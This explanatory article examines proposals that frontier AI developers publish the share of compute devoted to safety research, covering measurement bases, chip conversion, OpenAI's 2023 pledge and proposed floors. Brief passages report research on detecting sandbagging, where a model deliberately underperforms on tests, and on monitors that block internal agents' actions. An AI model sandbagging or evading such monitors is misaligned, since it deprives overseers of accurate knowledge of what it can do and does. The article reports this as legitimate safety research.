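# Requiring AI developers to disclose the share of compute and effort they spend on safety

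## What a safety share measures and why outsiders ask for it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Each of them divides the working time of a very large number of specialised chips between serving customers, building stronger models and making models less likely to cause harm. The safety share is the part that goes to the last of these purposes, as a percentage of a stated total. A company can also work it out for money or for staff time. Some researchers, policy groups and AI companies want developers to publish the figure. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put out an estimate for one week in July of about 6 percent of its research compute, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

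### Compute and chip-hours

Compute, the processing work that chips do, is one of the three technical inputs to an AI model, alongside data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but compute depends on physical chips, which sit in data centres, use a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that outsiders can detect compute, suppliers and governments can withhold it, and companies can measure and report it. This helps explain why proposals to make safety effort visible so often begin with chips.

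Compute is usually measured in chip-hours, or GPU-hours. One chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and a GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip that most AI work runs on. A new chip does far more in an hour than an old one, so analysts convert mixed fleets into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from around 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. A week has 168 hours, so 1.7 million H100-equivalents could supply roughly 286 million H100-hours in a week, and one percent of that is close to 3 million. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and real performance varies.

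### Where the chip-hours go

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, the long computation in which a model that the company means to release learns from data. Before committing to such a run, a company carries out many experiments, mostly smaller trial runs that test a new algorithm, a different mix of data or a change to the training method. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. Companies also use compute for evaluations, in which staff give a finished or half-trained model a set of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves.

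A newer use is the internal agent, an AI system that writes code and starts experiments inside the company with limited human direction. Each step an agent takes is inference, which means running a trained model to get an output. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

The main use of compute outside research is inference for paying customers, through chat applications and programming interfaces. Developers also run safeguard classifiers, which are models that check customers' requests and the answers for misuse. Some chips are idle because they are spares, their machine is down, or their rack is new and not yet in use.

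*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shows what a published breakdown might look like, using illustrative numbers.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
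| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

"Capabilities" here means anything that helps make models more capable. This includes final training runs, most experiments, generating and filtering training data, and the internal agents that support this work. Evaluations and agents may or may not count as capabilities work, depending on the project they serve. Safety research has to fit mostly into the 4 percent that is not capabilities work.

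Real figures on this split are scarce. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73 percent of one frontier company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to the company's 2026 accounts. That is close to the 79 percent in Dean and Larsen's example, though their figure is a share of chip-hours, not spending.

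### What safety research is

Safety research aims to make AI models less likely to cause harm. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), which covers Anthropic's estimate, lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples. Alignment means trying to make a model behave as people intend, and interpretability means studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

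If AI systems come to outperform the people who oversee them, those people will need a way to train systems stronger than they are. Researchers study this problem on a small scale by having a weak model supervise a strong one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project in which Claude agents worked on the problem. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

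In a second project, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. AISI published the results in December 2025. The evaluation was an auditing game, in which one team typically prepares models, some with a hidden trait, and another team tries to find out which ones have it. Detecting sandbagging matters because every other safety test loses value if a model can hide what it is able to do.

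The third example is the study of monitors for AI agents. Anthropic runs one automated monitor that examines each action of its internal agents before the action goes ahead, and a second that reviews records afterwards. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the first monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Measuring and improving such a monitor is research, but running it every day is closer to operations, so a definition of safety compute has to specify whether the daily running counts.

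These projects need very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At that rate, $18,000 pays for about 35 seconds. A monitor that checks every action needs more compute each time the company adds agents, and testing a supervision method on full-sized models would take far more compute than testing it on small ones. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, and that some of it depends more on human expertise. A small safety share is therefore weak evidence of neglect on its own.

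Safety work can also make models more capable, an effect known as spillover. For example, a method that lets a weak supervisor train a strong model would interest anyone who wants models to perform tasks for which correct answers are hard to obtain, whether or not they care about safety. Dean and Larsen count work that helps both safety and capability as capabilities compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They prefer to err towards the capabilities label because they want to slow AI progress, and a loose definition would let companies relabel their work. For someone who wants to know how much safety work a company does, this rule gives too low a figure, because it leaves out safety research that is also useful in other ways.

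### Competition for the same chips

A company that gives chips to safety research must take them from something else, at least until it can obtain more. In a filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, and says that demand for compute has historically exceeded supply. This flexibility has limits, since Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs poorly.

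Gan's economic model makes the trade explicit. Write *x* for the share of compute in capability research, *s* for safety research and *i* for customers. Then

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1,

and any increase in *s* has to come out of *x* or *i*. Gan starts from 50, 5 and 45 percent. Suppose the company doubles its safety share to 10 percent. If customers pay for this, they lose five of their 45 points, a cut of about 11 percent. If capability research pays, it loses five of its 50 points. Gan assumes in the baseline that the pace of research varies with the square root of the compute behind it, so capability would advance at about 95 percent of its former speed (the square root of 0.9). The exact numbers depend on that assumption. What does not depend on it is that somebody inside the company has to give up chips that they could have used, and commercial pressure favours the customers and the next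 model.

The share of compute a company devotes to safety can also fall while the amount rises. In Gan's scenario, the company's compute doubles every six months, so a steady 5 percent share provides twice as many chip-hours after six months. If the share fell from 5 to 3 percent over that period, it would still provide 20 percent more chip-hours than at the start.

### The share and its base

A safety share is safety compute divided by a total, called the base. A company has to choose what counts as safety compute and which total to use.

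Dean and Larsen's example shows how much the safety share depends on what counts as safety and which total is used as the base. Non-capabilities research is 4 percent of all compute. It is 5.9 percent of research and development compute, which is 68 percent of the total (64 for capabilities and 4 for other research). If the safeguard classifiers also count as safety, the share of all compute is 8 percent. If 6 of the 64 points of capabilities work went to safety projects with some spillover, a company that counted those projects, left out the classifiers and used research and development as its base could report 14.7 percent for the same use of chips.

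The same difficulty arises in rules that depend on how much compute went into a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) starts with the principle of counting everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, because a narrow definition could be used to exclude certain activities. Developers reporting a safety share can also have an incentive to undercount, since leaving capability experiments out of the total makes the percentage larger.

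### Why outsiders ask

People outside the companies can't observe how a laboratory divides its compute between safety and capability, and they have to estimate even the total. Epoch AI derived its figure for OpenAI from the data-centre electrical capacity that the company had disclosed. For Anthropic it relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo, and for Google and Meta it could offer only a rough guess at how much of the parent company's compute the AI laboratories use. The split is harder to infer than the total. A cloud provider may be able to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, Gan notes, but separating safety research from capability research is more difficult. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what goes on inside AI laboratories and offers compute allocation as one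 of three measurements that would help.

The second reason is that research is changing. When people did nearly all of the work, the number of safety researchers gave outsiders a rough idea of the effort, but that number is less informative now. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that running an experiment takes almost no human time but still uses compute.

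Tadepalli shows how labour and compute combine using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Quadrupling labour alone raises progress by a factor of about 2.1, while quadrupling both raises it fourfold. The formula describes software progress in general, and nobody has shown that safety research follows it. But if safety research behaves at all similarly, a safety team with plenty of AI agents and few chips will not be able to run enough experiments. The agents need chips too, so a company's division of compute increasingly determines both how much labour safety research has and how many ideas it can test.

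Policy groups have drawn different requests from this. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, wants quarterly, confidential filings to the US government about the automation of AI research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for companies to share such information with the public. Neither request is specifically for a safety share, though one would fit naturally into either kind of report. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes incentives that would move resources from risky automated research into safety work or wider use of AI once a threshold is crossed. It would be hard to tell whether the resources had moved without some record of where they went.

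### Disclosure, target and floor

The debate uses similar names for three kinds of commitment. A disclosure duty requires a company to report its safety share, whatever the size. A voluntary target is a level a company sets for itself. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. A floor is a required minimum. Gan cites as an example the AI Futures Project's proposal for minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research. Some experts have also called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

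A company whose safety share is 4 percent would comply with a disclosure duty by reporting that figure accurately, as it would if the share were 1 percent. If it had promised 20 percent, it would have broken its word, and the consequences would depend on who noticed and cared. If a rule required at least 10 percent, the company would be breaking it, and a regulator could act.

A cap on capability research also differs, because it limits one use of chips without requiring that the freed chips go to safety research. When Dean and Larsen cut capabilities compute in their example from 66 percent (the 64 in the table plus the 2 percent of customer traffic) to 20 percent, the share used to serve customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent.

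A floor or a cap depends on a trustworthy figure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research needs regular reports of how a company uses its compute, checked by outside auditors, because the company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody is watching. A government could require disclosure without setting a floor or a cap, and so before deciding what the right safety share is.

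## Choosing what to ask for: a target, a floor or a published figure

The best-known early proposals started with a number but included little about how anyone would find out whether a company had reached it. A third, 20 percent and 25 percent have all had backers since 2023. These figures measure different things. The one-third figure is a share of money, the 20 percent is a share of the compute one company had secured by a particular date, and the 25 percent is a share of all the computing a company does.

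### The call for a third of research budgets

In October 2023 the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with about twenty colleagues, published an open letter, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, repeated the call in *Science* in May 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety is a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. In October 2023 its participants also asked leading developers to commit a third of their AI research and development to safety, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

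The unit in all of these is a research budget, which pays for salaries, data and equipment as well as chips. A company could therefore get much closer to a third by hiring safety researchers, while barely changing the share of its compute that goes to safety. Using budgets also suits the public funders being addressed, since research councils have grants to divide but few chips.

The *Science* paper counts a wide range of research as safety, including work on making models honest and robust, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways for society to withstand misuse. It also counts reducing bias and making AI reflect the values of the many groups it affects. A company could therefore fairly count work on bias in a consumer product towards the one-third share, though that work would fit poorly with the examples Anthropic gives for its own estimate.

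Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues described the third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, and contrasted it with an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They did not calculate the third from an estimate of how much research the problem needs. "Comparable" is also loose, because if the rest of the budget goes to capabilities, a company spends one dollar on safety for every two on capabilities. The two are equal only if another third goes to something else. The fraction is useful for conveying that safety should be a major part of the budget, but it is a weaker basis for a legal minimum, because a company could reasonably ask why 30 percent would be unlawful and 34 percent would not.

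### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a new team that would try to work out within four years how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this effort over the next four years.

Those three words tie the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured on one day in 2023. Epoch AI's estimates, cited earlier, put the company at around 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the 2023 figure approximates what OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge, 20 percent of it is 20,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 percent of the 2025 total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while the safety share of its compute fell below 2 percent. The approximation is rough, because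 "secured" could also cover chips on order.

The phrase "over the next four years" is also ambiguous. It could mean 20,000 chips working on the problem throughout the four years, or a fixed quantity of chip-hours spread over that period. If that quantity were 20 percent of what the 2023 fleet could do in one year, the work would occupy an average of 5,000 chips.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute and had turned down the team's requests for chips. In July five US senators wrote to ask the company, among other things, whether it would honour the commitment.

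OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not a specific team, and that it continued to uphold it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, made the same point publicly. The announcement had given a narrower purpose and a period of four years, and critics accused the company of rewriting its promise.

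Both accounts could be accurate. The reported refusals concern one team, and a company can give one team too little compute while using a good deal on other work it calls safety, such as testing a product before release or filtering harmful requests. To tell whether OpenAI was on track to meet its pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute it had secured in July 2023, how many chip-hours it had since charged to the pledge, and which projects had used them. The reply on the pledge included none of this information. Without it, outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI kept the pledge even after the four years end in July 2027.

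### Floors of 70 and 25 percent

Interest in compulsory minimums grew in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about "pacing" automated AI research, which means delaying the arrival of AI systems of a given capability. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Within about a week, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had drafted a set of domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, which it called tentative.

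One of its options combines two floors. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70 percent of its total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. Compute donated to outside safety non-profits would also count. That leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research and development. The US government would set the minimums, and outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would check compliance.

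Gan's economic model gives a rough estimate of how much the two floors would slow capability progress. It starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. The floors would change these shares to 5, 25 and 70. Under Gan's square-root assumption, capability would then advance at about 32 percent of its former speed (the square root of 5/50). The AI Futures Project expects some spillover from the safety work and models it as another 5 points of capability research, which would raise the figure to about 45 percent (the square root of 10/50).

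Most of the slowdown comes from the floor for customers. The group says that this floor would be enough to pace frontier development on its own, and that a safety floor would do the same only if it were high enough. Combining them lets companies keep earning money while they do more safety research. A safety floor alone is weaker because the company decides which uses lose chips. It could take all of them from customers and leave its capability research unchanged.

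People disagree about whether that would be a bad result. Gan compares the two sources by how much risk each removes for a given loss to customers. Taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. Taking compute from customers avoids that delay. In the baseline, taking it from customers removes more risk for the same loss if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of compute once the period of rapid progress is over, and taking it from capability research removes more if they would receive less. The answer also changes when capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute at the start. The frontier company with at least 73 percent of its compute spending outside paying customers is above that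 threshold.

In Gan's scenario, extra safety research paid for by customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is smaller. Those probabilities are inputs chosen by judgement, and Gan presents the results as conditional on them. The results are useful for comparing rules, but they don't measure how dangerous AI is.

The model also bears on whether a government can choose a fixed percentage before it knows how well safety research works. Committing early to a constant share, one of the rules Gan tested, has little downside as long as safety work does not also advance capability. That condition is hard to meet if, as the AI Futures Project thinks, most research will turn out to do both. When spillover is large, the same percentage produces less safety for each unit of delay or lost customer service, and a government that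 has already fixed the number cannot easily change it.

The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety floor of about 5 percent, low enough that no great harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The floor would rise to around 25 percent once the arrangement seems to produce safety progress without much capability progress. The group also recommends that the government and companies pilot a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent straight away. It would have companies publish the work instead of relying on a definition of safety research, and working out what they may redact will take practice. The full floors would apply by the time AI can completely automate software engineering. Group members' median estimates for that range from 2027 to 2030.

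Gan finds that customer-funded safety compute is best spent early, relative to what customers get, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk of everything that follows. A floor that climbs from 5 to 25 percent during the most dangerous months would do the reverse. The two recommendations are compatible only if the pilot ends before those months begin, which is a reason to start it soon.

A 5 percent floor may require little change from the companies that already do the most. Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent is a share of research compute. If research took 68 percent of all its compute, as in Dean and Larsen's illustrative company, the estimate would equal about 4 percent of the total. Anthropic would then need only a small increase to reach 5 percent, although work it keeps private would not count. To reach 25 percent, it would need about six times as much.

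The group does not think floors are the best long-term rule. A constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. The group prefers a limit on the risk from each company, for example 1 percent a month, as estimated by independent assessors. But assessors can disagree, companies will pressure them, and a government could push them to punish a company it dislikes. A compute floor applies equally to every company, and breaches are easier to prove.

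Companies that wanted to adopt a floor together, without waiting for a law, would face antitrust risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US antitrust law could treat coordinated pacing commitments as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the law firm considers government involvement, and possibly new legislation, important. A company can publish its own figure without such an agreement.

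Some advocates of slower development don't ask for a safety share. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits and pacing. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the speed limit is a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve the next generation. Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 further transfers under way, and postponed the first training stage of its next model from November to January. A published safety share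 of compute would reflect little of this. The transfers would show up in a share of staff time, and the postponement might raise the safety share of compute for a few weeks because a large training run was missing from the total.

### Proposals to publish

The Institute for Progress asks for the broadest range of information. It wants companies and industry bodies to publish metrics on AI capabilities, on how far AI has taken over research, and on how companies manage the risks. The metrics include a breakdown of the compute each company actually uses, with categories such as pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training), reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, other later training, research other than training, and commercial inference. They also include the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones.

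Safety research is missing from those examples. A company could follow the recommendation and readers still couldn't work out its safety share, because safety projects would be scattered across reinforcement learning, later training and other research. IFP proposes that employees press their managers to publish this kind of information and that companies rebuild the habit of openness through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. It does not want a law to compel publication, and reserves legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Elsewhere, its plan addresses how much should go to safety, listing the question among the guidelines it would like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draw up.

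Anthropic's request for figures on compute allocation is closer to a safety share. Lifland proposes more demanding audited reports, which he calls verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), that would show how a company divides its compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and outside customers.

The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What it demands | Of whom | Share of what |
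|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | At least a third for safety and ethical use | Companies and public funders | AI research and development budget |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20 percent over four years | Itself | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| AI Futures Project | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Frontier companies, by law | All compute |
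| IFP | Publication of compute use by task, without a legal mandate | Frontier companies and industry bodies | No safety share |
| Anthropic | Publication of compute allocation | Frontier companies | Research compute, in its own estimate |
| Lifland | Regular, audited reports of compute use | Frontier companies | All compute |

The last column greatly affects how demanding a number is. In Dean and Larsen's example, research and development takes 68 percent of compute, so a third of it is about 23 percent of the total, close to the AI Futures Project's 25 percent. But if 70 percent must go to customers, only 30 percent remains for all research, and a 25 percent safety floor would take up five-sixths of that.

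### Whether publication should come first

Lifland argues, with medium confidence, that nearly every way of slowing AI development depends on VCAD. He notes that even a rule about safeguards needs a means of stopping work. If a government requires companies to monitor their internal agents properly before any large training run, it must be able to prevent the run when a company fails to do so, and to verify that none of the company's data centres is carrying it out. Similarly, under a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job runs the new model, that the company is not using the customer version for its own research, and that all its chips are accounted for.

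His other argument is that if a rule delayed training runs but not other research, researchers would keep finding better methods and the company would build up a stock of unused improvements. Rivals or foreign states could steal these during the delay, and progress could jump when the government approved the next run. Slowing the research itself avoids this. Lifland favours doing so by limiting research compute, which requires a reliable account of where the compute goes.

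The argument is strong for an audited account of all compute but weaker for publishing the share spent on safety. To enforce a cap on AI research, auditors need to know how much compute research uses. They need a separate figure for safety only if the cap exempts safety research or the law also sets a safety floor. Lifland says public disclosure is desirable but less necessary than verification. A government that cared only about enforcement could keep the reports confidential.

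VCAD is better understood as a part that most rules share than as a stage that must be finished before any rule begins. In its earlier post, the AI Futures Project said that the US government could require pacing immediately, with essentially no further preparation. It thought that harsh penalties, together with interviews and whistleblower protection, might be enough to verify the floor for customers, though it preferred auditors. Lifland puts disclosure ahead of any limit, but in that post the Project recommended piloting the floors themselves over setting up verification with nothing to enforce. A government could introduce a 5 percent floor and the reports that check it on the same day.

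A practical advantage of disclosure is that it needs no agreed number, since none of the proposed numbers comes with a calculation showing that it is enough. Published figures would also help in choosing a number. If they showed that the leading companies devote 3 to 6 percent of their compute to safety, a 5 percent floor would affect some of them, while a 25 percent floor would force all of them to make drastic changes. At present, anyone proposing a floor has to guess how much it would require companies to change.

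Disclosure may also take little work to check. *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation*, an online essay, argues that auditors could verify compute spending with existing tools, including spending on chips rented through intermediaries. The essay accepts that companies would be tempted to disguise AI spending as spending on other products, and would rely on severe financial and criminal penalties for executives to deter them. These checks cover total spending, which invoices record. Dividing the total by purpose takes more work, because someone has to decide what thousands of internal projects are for.

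One objection is that a published number changes nothing by itself. OpenAI's pledge drew press reports and a letter from senators, yet the only immediate result was a reinterpretation of the promise. But that pledge came without reporting. Regular figures would have given the senators something definite to ask about and made a change of definition visible when it happened.

Publishing safety shares could also influence companies through recruitment. Amodei says that responsible practices have drawn many recruits to Anthropic, and that he tells new recruits to mention those practices to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in adopting them. Candidates could easily compare published safety shares. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead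 rivals about what attracts staff, but he thinks the effects are usually good. Neither offers measurements, so the size of this pressure is unknown. Publication could also lead a company that devotes 10 percent to safety to reduce its share if it learns that its competitors devote 3 percent.

Companies will not reliably publish figures voluntarily. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that companies were unlikely to share their compute allocation unilaterally, because doing so would not be in their competitive interest. Anthropic published its estimate of 6 percent of research compute soon afterwards, so the prediction was too pessimistic in at least one case. Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. The estimate does not contradict him, since efforts also include people,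 policy work and public information, but it lets readers judge for themselves whether the fraction is substantial.

Relabelling is a more serious difficulty. A company whose safety percentage is public has a reason to count borderline projects as safety work. thezvi sees the same weakness in compulsory risk reports. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game, and he points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a Californian law alongside the policy it treats as its own. A floor makes relabelling more tempting, because calling a capability project safety research would let a company comply with the law without giving up any chips, whereas under a disclosure duty it would improve the company's reputation. A vague definition of safety research is therefore more worrying in a floor than in a published figure. IFP's categories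 are harder to manipulate, because pre-training and customer inference are distinct technical operations, but they avoid the problem only by leaving out the safety share, which is the number people want.

Companies also object that figures about compute would reveal their plans. IFP considers this risk manageable because it thinks leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the general technical facts, and that the public interest in how individual companies automate research outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for particular breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Experience with outside evaluators gives companies a somewhat better case, since thezvi reports that labs that promised evaluators employee-like access have withheld some of it to protect intellectual property.

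How much a report reveals depends on its detail and frequency. Competitors would learn almost nothing from a single quarterly safety percentage about which methods a company is trying. But if the company published daily totals split by type of work, they would see a sudden rise in pre-training and know the day it began training its next large model.

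## Choosing the total the share is measured against

A company that reports a safety share can measure it against all the compute it has, the part it uses, the part it devotes to research, or its research spending in dollars. Existing proposals and estimates use all of these except compute in use.

### The same company at 4 percent and at 11 percent

In Dean and Larsen's example, customers take 19 percent of compute, customer traffic reused in training 2, safeguard classifiers 4, capabilities research 64, other research 4 and idle chips 7. If all the other research is safety research, the company can report any of the following figures.

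| Base | What the base contains | Division | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 19 + 2 + 4 + 64 + 4 + 7 = 100 | 4 ÷ 100 | 4.0% |
| Compute in use | 100 − 7 = 93 | 4 ÷ 93 | 4.3% |
| Research compute | 64 + 4 = 68 | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Research compute plus classifiers, with classifiers counted as safety | 64 + 4 + 4 = 72 | 8 ÷ 72 | 11.1% |

The company uses its chips the same way in every row. The last row changes the definition of safety compute as well as the total, and whether classifiers count as safety compute is a separate question. If they do, they have to be included in the total too. A company that added them to the safety figure but not to the total would get 8 ÷ 68, or 11.8 percent. The 2 points of customer traffic could also be counted in the total, because the company would otherwise have to generate that training data itself. Adding them to research compute gives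 4 ÷ 70, or 5.7 percent.

All compute is the hardest base for a company to shrink, since it doesn't depend on where research ends and other work begins. Outsiders can also check it roughly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. That is precise enough to expose a company that left out half its chips, but not one that left out a tenth. But this base rises and falls with sales. If the illustrative company rented another 25 points of compute to serve new customers, its safety share would drop from 4 to 3.2 percent (4 ÷ 125), even though its safety and capability researchers each had as many chips as before.

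Serving new customers does not change research compute, and using it as the total compares safety work with the work that creates stronger models. But it can make a change look larger than it is. In a second version of the example, Dean and Larsen cut capabilities research to 19 percent and raise other research to 11 percent. The safety share of all compute nearly triples, from 4 to 11 percent. The safety share of research compute rises about sixfold, from 5.9 to 36.7 percent (11 ÷ 30), because capabilities research has also shrunk. Moving 28 points from capabilities research to customers would raise the share of research compute from 5.9 to 10 percent (4 ÷ 40) even if the company did no extra safety work.

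The argument for counting only compute in use is that nobody can do safety research on a rack that is not yet running. A fast-growing company will always have some idle chips. If the illustrative company received new racks equal to 15 percent of its current compute, its share of all compute would fall from 4 to 3.5 percent (4 ÷ 115) until they were running, while its share of compute in use would stay at 4.3 percent. But the company decides which chips count as idle, and the more it counts as idle, the higher its percentage. For example, it could classify chips that a team has reserved but is not using as either idle or in use.

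A rule that sets a minimum safety share has to specify one total to measure it against. A disclosure rule can instead require developers to report each part of their compute in chip-hours, with idle chips listed separately, so readers can calculate whichever percentage they want. This seems the better design, because any single total would hide something that the others show.

### Converting unlike chips to one unit

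The company can add up the parts only after converting the compute from its different chips to a common unit. Dean and Larsen want companies to log the chip type for every job, and their sample entries include Nvidia's H100 and the newer GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2.

Epoch AI converts other chips into H100 equivalents by their rated speed. It divides the number of 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers, which AI work can tolerate) that a chip can perform each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. A Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100, and a GB200 counts as 2.53. Converting by electrical power would give different ratios. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs about 1,453 watts in a data centre, including its share of the server and other equipment, and a GB200 about 2,090 watts, so a GB200 would equal 1.44 H100s.

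The choice matters most when safety and capability teams use different chips, for example if safety researchers have 10,000 H100s and capability researchers have 90,000 GB200s.

| Unit | Safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10.0% |
| H100-equivalents by power | 10,000 | about 139,500 | 7.2% |
| H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed | 10,000 | 237,700 | 4.2% |

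If both teams used the same mixture of chips, the ratio would cancel out and all three rows would agree. A company that keeps its newest chips for training large models and gives older ones to safety research has a clear interest in counting chips, or at least in using a low ratio for the new ones.

No single conversion ratio between chips is right for every job, because some jobs depend on how fast a chip calculates and others on its memory or the connections between chips. Dean and Larsen therefore include the ratios in the list of things a company should publish. Readers can then redo the sum with different ratios and see whether a higher safety share came from new work or from a new ratio. A company that changes its ratios should also recalculate its earlier figures, because otherwise the reported share will jump even if the underlying work hasn't changed.

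### Whose chips count

Ownership is a poor test of which chips to count in a developer's total. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the test would leave both companies with almost nothing to report. It would also put chips in the wrong company's total. The chips Google rents to Anthropic would count toward Google's total, although Google DeepMind cannot use them. SpaceXAI, itself a frontier developer, has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The balance between owned and rented chips can also change. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

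Epoch AI counts the compute a developer uses, regardless of who owns it. This works well for rented chips but is harder to apply to developers that belong to larger groups. For Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, Epoch AI tries to include frontier AI and basic research and exclude the group's ordinary business, such as choosing which advertisements to show, but it acknowledges that the boundary is imprecise. A disclosure law would still have to define that boundary. If a group's advertising systems used as much compute as its laboratory, including them in the total would halve the reported share.

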